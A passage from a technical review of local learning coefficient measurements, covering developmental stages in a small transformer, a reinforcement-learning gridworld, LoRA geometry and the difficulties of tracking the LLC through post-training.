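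In a toy test with the loss w², the uncorrected variance gave 6.83, of which noise should account for 6.25. The corrected version gave 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size. For the loss (xy)², the corrected version gave 0.43, close to the 0.42 that Cai calculated for the settings used. This result is below the limit of 0.5 because of the logarithm.

Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In each network, the corrected estimate fell until some point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected estimate kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at epoch 40, which was enough to hide the turning point.

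The turning point is reproducible, but its meaning is less clear. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether strength, though its size ranged from 5 to 101 depending on tether strength. The rise disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the losses, so it may reflect the slope at the checkpoint more than any change in degeneracy.

Batch noise is a smaller problem for the method that Hoogland and colleagues used, because it tends to cancel out in an average. The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Cai also computed the average-based estimate with three different baselines. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rose by 121 with the usual baseline, the checkpoint's own loss. It fell by 26 with the lowest loss the sampler found, and by 412 with a baseline from the end of training. At epoch 1, the usual baseline gave an estimate of −3,161. The choice of baseline,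 which the theory leaves open for such checkpoints, can evidently change whether the estimated LLC rises or falls.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 updates on ordinary text. Estimating its LLC at every checkpoint took around 200 hours on one graphics card. They divided the run wherever the LLC curve flattened, then looked for changes in the model that matched the resulting periods:

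| Stage | Updates | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

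Two measurements that don't depend on the LLC give good support for the first boundary. Around update 900, the model's predictions came closest to those of a simple table of which token follows which. Deleting the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to its loss before that point, but clearly increased it afterward.

The later structures match the stage boundaries less closely. An induction head needs a first-layer head that passes on the identity of the previous token. That first-layer head and the future induction head began to share part of the residual stream during LM2, before this could be detected in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The previous-token heads continued to strengthen through LM4. The circuit therefore developed over three of the five stages, and the boundaries mark when parts of it became easy to measure.

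Other work has also found that parts of a model change before its overall performance does. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, report that attention patterns improve while the loss is still flat, and that intervening on attention changes how long the plateau lasts. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually acquired induction-like behaviour, and the model as a whole changed sharply only because the heads' contributions added up.

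The fall in the LLC during LM3 is hard to explain with the free energy argument. The loss fell too, and a solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC has the lower free energy at every n, so there is no crossover to explain why the change came at update 6,500 and not earlier. In the second model, which learned linear regression from examples in its context, the LLC fell by 56 over two stages in which many of its normalisation weights shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories do not account for such stages.

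The fall in LM3 is also small. Under the researchers' settings, a gradient with a norm of just under 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.57 if the loss were locally linear. But the gradient would have had to grow during LM3 to produce the fall, and the same fall appeared in all five runs, which used different seeds. The fall therefore seems more likely to be a real change than an artefact.

LM5 is the least understood stage, even though it takes up two thirds of the run. The loss fell by nearly as much as during LM4, so the model was still learning. In three of the five runs, the method split LM5 in two, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split.

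The stages with known structures may also contain structures that nobody has looked for. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same model by measuring how changes to each attention head affect the loss on particular tokens. It found a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces and line breaks, which began to separate during LM2 and LM3.

### Where to draw the line

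To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or reached a low point within some tolerance of zero. They state that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the tolerance.

Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. The LLC starts to fall at update 6,500 and starts to rise again at update 8,500, and these turning points would appear on any time scale. At updates 900 and 17,000, the LLC rises both before and after the boundary, so the boundary marks a pause in the rise. Whether a pause counts can depend on the tolerance and on the use of log time. If the LLC rises by 1 every 1,000 updates, its slope against log time is 1 at update 1,000 and 10 at update 10,000, so the same rate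 of increase is less likely to count as a pause later in training.

The estimates also look steadier than they are. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random number generator to the same seed at every checkpoint, so each estimate used the same noise and batches. This makes sense for comparing neighbouring checkpoints, but a smooth curve is then only weak evidence that each estimate is precise.

Another study drew its boundaries quite differently. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. They describe three stages:

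1. The model quickly learns to sort, and the LLC rises.
2. The loss and the LLC flatten while both heads handle overlapping ranges of numbers.
3. The heads divide the numbers between them, and the LLC falls.

The second stage starts when the loss and the LLC level off, but the third starts when the number of independent directions that the heads' matrices use begins to drop. The second stage is also a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues define stages as periods of change, with plateaus as the boundaries between them, so under their rule the list-sorting model's second stage could become a boundary.

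The training data also affected how the heads developed. When the numbers in each list were closer together, one head handled a smaller and smaller range of numbers and eventually began to suppress numbers instead of copying them. A named structure at the end of training may therefore have developed gradually rather than through a sudden change.

The researchers have become more cautious. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop version of the language-model study by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, described "discrete developmental stages". The version published in 2025 calls the stages approximate and the evidence for a link between degeneracy and development suggestive.

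### Recognising a stage after the fact

Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC largely retrospective, like most evidence for internal warning signs. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

The method can confirm a boundary only after the model has passed it, because a low point in the slope of the LLC curve is recognisable only once the slope has started to rise again. Someone monitoring a run could still use the LLC to detect that something has changed, without knowing in advance what to look for. To show that the LLC predicts anything, they would have to fix the settings on some runs, then state what the curve implies for a new run before measuring the new structure separately.

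For LM1 to LM4, Hoogland and colleagues' results come closer to passing the four tests than any of the post-training results so far. They partly pass test 1, because the LLC pauses between periods of change, but the pauses are brief and LM1 has no plateau before it. They largely pass test 2, because measurements of predictions and attention change in the same periods, although not always at the boundaries. The same four stages appear in all five runs, which is good evidence that they pass test 3. The evidence is weakest for test 4, because two of the four boundaries can depend on the tolerance and the tether may affect the curve throughout. LM5 fails test 2. The turning point that Cai found passes test 3 because it recurs across networks, but it fails test 4 because it disappears without the linear part of the loss. The list-sorting stages do not pass test 2, because their boundaries come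 from different measures at different times.

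## Learning coefficients in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The LLC curves described so far come from networks that learn to predict or classify. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct answers, and fine-tuning often trains LoRA matrices rather than the full weights. Two studies from 2026 extend the theory to these cases, though neither follows a language model through post-training.

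### From loss to regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, and its regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's own. They then define a distribution over the weights w:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) · e^(−nG(w))

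Here φ is a prior, n is the number of episodes seen so far, and G is the regret estimated from them. The researchers borrow from control theory the principle that probability should fall exponentially with cost. They need it because a reward is not a probability, so Bayes' rule alone does not give this formula.

Agents often learn from episodes that an earlier version of the policy produced, so the estimate of G reweights each episode. If the earlier policy had a 10% chance of choosing a sequence of actions and the new one has a 20% chance, an episode with that sequence counts double.

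The free energy keeps its earlier form, with regret in place of loss:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

As before, the simpler solution dominates when n is small, and the more complex one dominates as n grows. Elliott and colleagues predict that regret will plateau and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC will rise with each drop.

The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if each action always has the same result and the model can represent an optimal policy. For a suboptimal local minimum, the proof also needs a bound on a variance, which must be checked case by case. The intermediate stages are suboptimal policies, so the theorem is least certain to hold for the policies it is meant to explain. It is also unproven that results about this distribution apply to gradient training. *Patterning* (2026), which uses the same theory to choose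 training data, calls this link "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

### Three policies in a gridworld

To test the prediction, Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse can move in four directions, and reaching the cheese after T steps earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor just below 1. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained from scratch with plain REINFORCE. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

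In a share α of episodes, the cheese was in a random cell, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, most runs passed through three policies:

| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
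| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC estimates come from 25 runs with different seeds, 23 of which showed all three policies. Regret fell and the LLC rose quickly at each transition, as predicted. If training stopped at the corner policy, the mouse would seem competent but would ignore the cheese whenever it was not on the way to the corner.

The researchers chose these values of α and γ because they produced two transitions in the largest share of runs. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped the corner policy. If the cheese is always in a random cell, the mouse has no reason to favour the corner, and the intermediate policies do not appear. The stages therefore depend on this combination of task and settings and are not a general result of reinforcement learning.

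The timing of the transitions gives mixed support to the free energy argument. A larger gap in regret between two policies should bring the switch forward. Elliott and colleagues note that lowering γ and raising α both increase the incentive to leave the drifting policy. They also fitted a formula for the number of updates before the corner policy appears:

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

With α at 0.6, lowering γ from 0.98 to 0.97 moves the switch earlier, from about 990 updates to 740, as the argument predicts. But with γ at 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the switch from 850 updates to 990. This fits the argument only if the LLC gap between the policies also grows with α. The delay may instead occur because more varied episodes make the gradient noisier, which the free energy does not describe.

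### What the gridworld estimates measure

Late training provides evidence that the LLC estimate measures something other than the regret. In every run, the estimate fell gradually after the mouse had learned the cheese policy, while the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues also rejected a linear relation between the two (p = 0.0001), but this is weaker evidence because the relation could be curved.

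They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner policy and the cheese policy are equally good. The estimate often still spiked or changed slope when the mouse switched between the two policies. These curves were much noisier than the originals, both within and between runs.

The sizes of the estimates need more caution. With the settings used, an estimate is 1,000 times the average increase in regret when the sampler disturbs the weights. An LLC of 329 therefore means that the disturbed policies lost 0.33 of reward on average, in a task where the maximum reward is 1 per episode. A loss that large is far from the limit of tiny changes in which the LLC is defined. Since reward cannot fall below zero, the estimate cannot exceed 1,000 times the policy's own expected reward, so better policies have a higher ceiling. This ceiling probably does not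 create the staircase, because 28 is far below any plausible ceiling for the drifting policy, but it could distort the height of the steps.

The drifting policy may not be a local minimum either. When the mouse is in the top row, moving up has no effect, so shifting probability from up to left would reduce the regret. The plateau looks more like a saddle or a region where training is slow. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics could then explain the stages without competition between free energies.

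This setting differs greatly from reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. The mouse starts with random weights and no skills, while a language model starts with most of its abilities in place. The language model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of four moves, and nobody can list its possible inputs or calculate its best achievable reward. One of the theory's conditions does hold for language models, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Elliott and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work.

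### When only the LoRA matrices train

In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) work out the LLC, which they call the real log canonical threshold, for a single layer adapted with LoRA. LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update BA has rank at most r.

They assume that the model has one output and that this output responds linearly to the update. Let h be the activation entering the layer for an input x, and let g describe how strongly the model's output responds to each entry of what the layer produces. The update then changes the output by

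⟨ghᵀ, BA⟩

which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. If some change to BA leaves this sum the same for every input, the data cannot reveal it. For example, if the third entry of h is always zero, nothing in the third column of BA matters.

Ferry and colleagues prove that if every low-rank change is visible, the LLC depends only on the size of the matrix, the rank of LoRA and the rank of the true update. If some changes are invisible, the LLC can be lower, by an amount that depends partly on the frozen network. LoRA modules in different layers can therefore have different LLCs even if they have the same number of parameters. In a small network adapted to rotated images of digits, the estimated LLC fell from the first adapted layer to the fourth.

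They also tried the language model RoBERTa, adapting one 768-by-768 matrix at a time with a rank of 8. If every such change to the matrix affected the loss, the LLC would be 6,112, but all the estimates were below 256. Much of this gap comes from the small dataset. With 512 training pairs and one output for each, the linearised loss can depend on at most 512 directions, and each contributes a half to the LLC, for a maximum of 256.

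Ferry and colleagues estimated the LLC only at fitted solutions, so the study has no LLC curve across checkpoints. For RoBERTa, they estimated it on the linear approximation instead of the real network. In the digits task, they measured the error of that approximation at each training step. The error was small at first but grew until it was about as large as the change in the output. They conclude that the theory describes the landscape around the pretrained model, not the whole course of fine-tuning.

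Their formula still shows how LoRA could produce a misleading curve. Training usually starts with a random A and with B set to zero. Suppose that every change to the matrix affects the model's output and that the pretrained matrix is already optimal. The loss then rises quadratically in all 768 × 8 entries of B, so the LLC at the start is 3,072. At a solution whose update has the full rank of 8, it is 6,112. The LLC of the LoRA weights could therefore nearly double because the update has gained rank, even though full fine-tuning would give an LLC of 768²/2, or 294,912, at both solutions.

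### Obstacles to a curve across post-training

The training objective changes between methods, and sometimes between updates. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents both the SFT loss, which uses fixed answers, and the objective of DAPO, a GRPO variant that uses answers sampled from the model. GRPO averages over whole answers, and the advantages in each group sum to zero. Without further penalties, its objective is therefore exactly zero at the weights that generated the answers, however well the model performs. LLCs calculated from a different objective at each checkpoint would not form a meaningful curve.

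Using regret throughout does not fully solve this, because many recipes also penalise distance from a reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the distribution over answers that such training aims for:

q(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π is the reference model's probability for answer y, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reference model is right 20% of the time, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The ideal result of training is then a model that is right 65% of the time. This is the minimum of the penalised objective, but regret is still falling there, so it is not a minimum of the regret. (This is also a distribution over answers, whereas Elliott and colleagues' distribution is over weights.)

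The practical remedy is to use one dataset and one loss for every checkpoint. The corner-only estimates in the gridworld are a precedent. Using a fixed set of written answers would also save a lot of computation. For each LLC estimate, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes. To produce that many answers at 200 tokens each, a language model would have to generate almost 29 billion tokens for every checkpoint.

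However, a fixed loss makes it less likely that any checkpoint is at a minimum. Early checkpoints are the least likely to be at one, since the model has only begun to learn the new task. With the sampler settings that Hoogland and colleagues used and a locally linear loss, a gradient of norm 3 gives an LLC estimate of −42, and a gradient of norm 1 gives −5. If training reduced the norm from 3 to 1, the estimate would rise by 37, more than it rose in any stage of their language model's training, even though the shape of the loss landscape had not changed. Anyone who plots LLC estimates across checkpoints should therefore plot the gradient norm next to them.

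Starting from a pretrained model also affects the theory, because the free energy formula treats the prior as a constant that becomes unimportant as n grows. In post-training, a sensible prior is concentrated around the pretrained weights, and n may be only a few thousand. After 10,000 examples, an LLC gap of 20 changes the free energy by 20 × log 10,000, or about 184. A Gaussian prior with a precision of 100, centered on the pretrained weights, adds the same amount for a solution at a distance of 1.9. Training could therefore reach a solution because it is close to the pretrained weights, regardless of its LLC. There is also no reason to expect the LLC to start low and climb, as it did in the gridworld, because a pretrained model already has a complex solution.

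The size of the effect is probably a bigger problem than the size of the model. Murfet, one of Elliott's co-authors, lists a summary of work in 2024 that reports using techniques from singular learning theory on models with billions of parameters. In the gridworld, the mouse learned a new policy at each step of the staircase, yet estimates of the final policy's LLC had a standard deviation of 85. A short run of GRPO may change a language model far less.

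Controls with meaningless training data would help separate learning from noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with DPO, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The weight update had a size of 1.37 in both cases and almost the same stable rank (roughly, how evenly it spreads over different directions). Accuracy on new pairs was 65% and 74% in two normal runs, but 51% in the control, close to guessing. Although these are not LLC measurements, they show that weight updates can have similar size and stable rank whether or not the model has learned the preferences.

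In *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, Reddy and Liu (2026) measured another property of the loss landscape after post-training, its curvature in the steepest direction. They trained all the weights of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to avoid artificially altering the landscape with LoRA. The curvature was 4,084 after GRPO alone and 1,403 after SFT followed by GRPO. This difference is weak evidence about the LLC, because with Hoogland and colleagues' settings a direction contributes 0.499 to the LLC estimate at the higher curvature and 0.498 at the lower one. Reddy and Liu measured only finished models, so their results do not show when the difference arose.

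### Pairing the LLC with features

A December 2026 search of preprints and the wider web found no study that measured both dictionary features and the LLC on the same post-training run, but the search did not cover forum posts systematically. Some of the material for such a study may already exist. Timaeus, the nonprofit research group where several of the gridworld researchers work, has uploaded a GRPO-trained version of the language model Pythia-1B.

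Pairing the LLC with feature tracking is attractive because the LLC does not depend on a dictionary. If the LLC and the features changed at the same checkpoints, a badly fitting dictionary could not explain both changes. Such a match would be evidence for test 2, provided that the loss, dataset and sampler settings stayed the same throughout. Timaeus also reports that the LLC can reveal boundaries that are not visible in the loss, so it might point to a period worth examining even when benchmark scores look smooth.

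A match between feature changes and a jump in the LLC would not show which features were responsible. Du and colleagues' dictionary has 12,288 features, and their 13 checkpoints form 12 intervals. If each feature's largest change fell in a random interval, about 1,000 features would match the jump by chance. To make a convincing case, researchers would have to name the features before seeing the LLC curve, or suppress them during training and check whether the jump moves or disappears. Even if a match recurs, something else, such as a sudden cut in the learning rate, could have caused both changes.

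A mismatch would not settle the question either, because the LLC summarises the surrounding loss landscape in one number, which can stay constant while features change. For example, rotations that cancel out between neighbouring matrices change the directions of features without changing the loss or the LLC. A model could also replace one mechanism with another of equal complexity.

The LLC can also change while the measured features stay the same. If layer 20 starts using the same features in a simpler way, the LLC of the whole model might fall, but a dictionary at layer 14 would not detect the change. The LLC's slow decline under the cheese policy resembles this case because the mouse's behaviour was already stable, although nobody measured its features. A refined LLC, which lets only some of the weights vary, would allow a narrower comparison. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating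 one for each layer, and researchers could compare it with features from the same layer.

The gridworld stages largely pass all four tests at the chosen settings, but they are not evidence about post-training. Regret has long plateaus between rapid drops (test 1), the LLC rises as the policy changes (test 2), and the sequence recurs in 23 of 25 runs (test 3). Test 4 is mostly met, because the exact regret needs no cut-off and the dates of the stages barely change when the researchers vary the cut-off for recognising a policy. The heights of the LLC steps are less reliable because they depend on the sampler. The LoRA study and Reddy and Liu's curvature measurements pass none of the tests, because neither follows its measure of the landscape through training.
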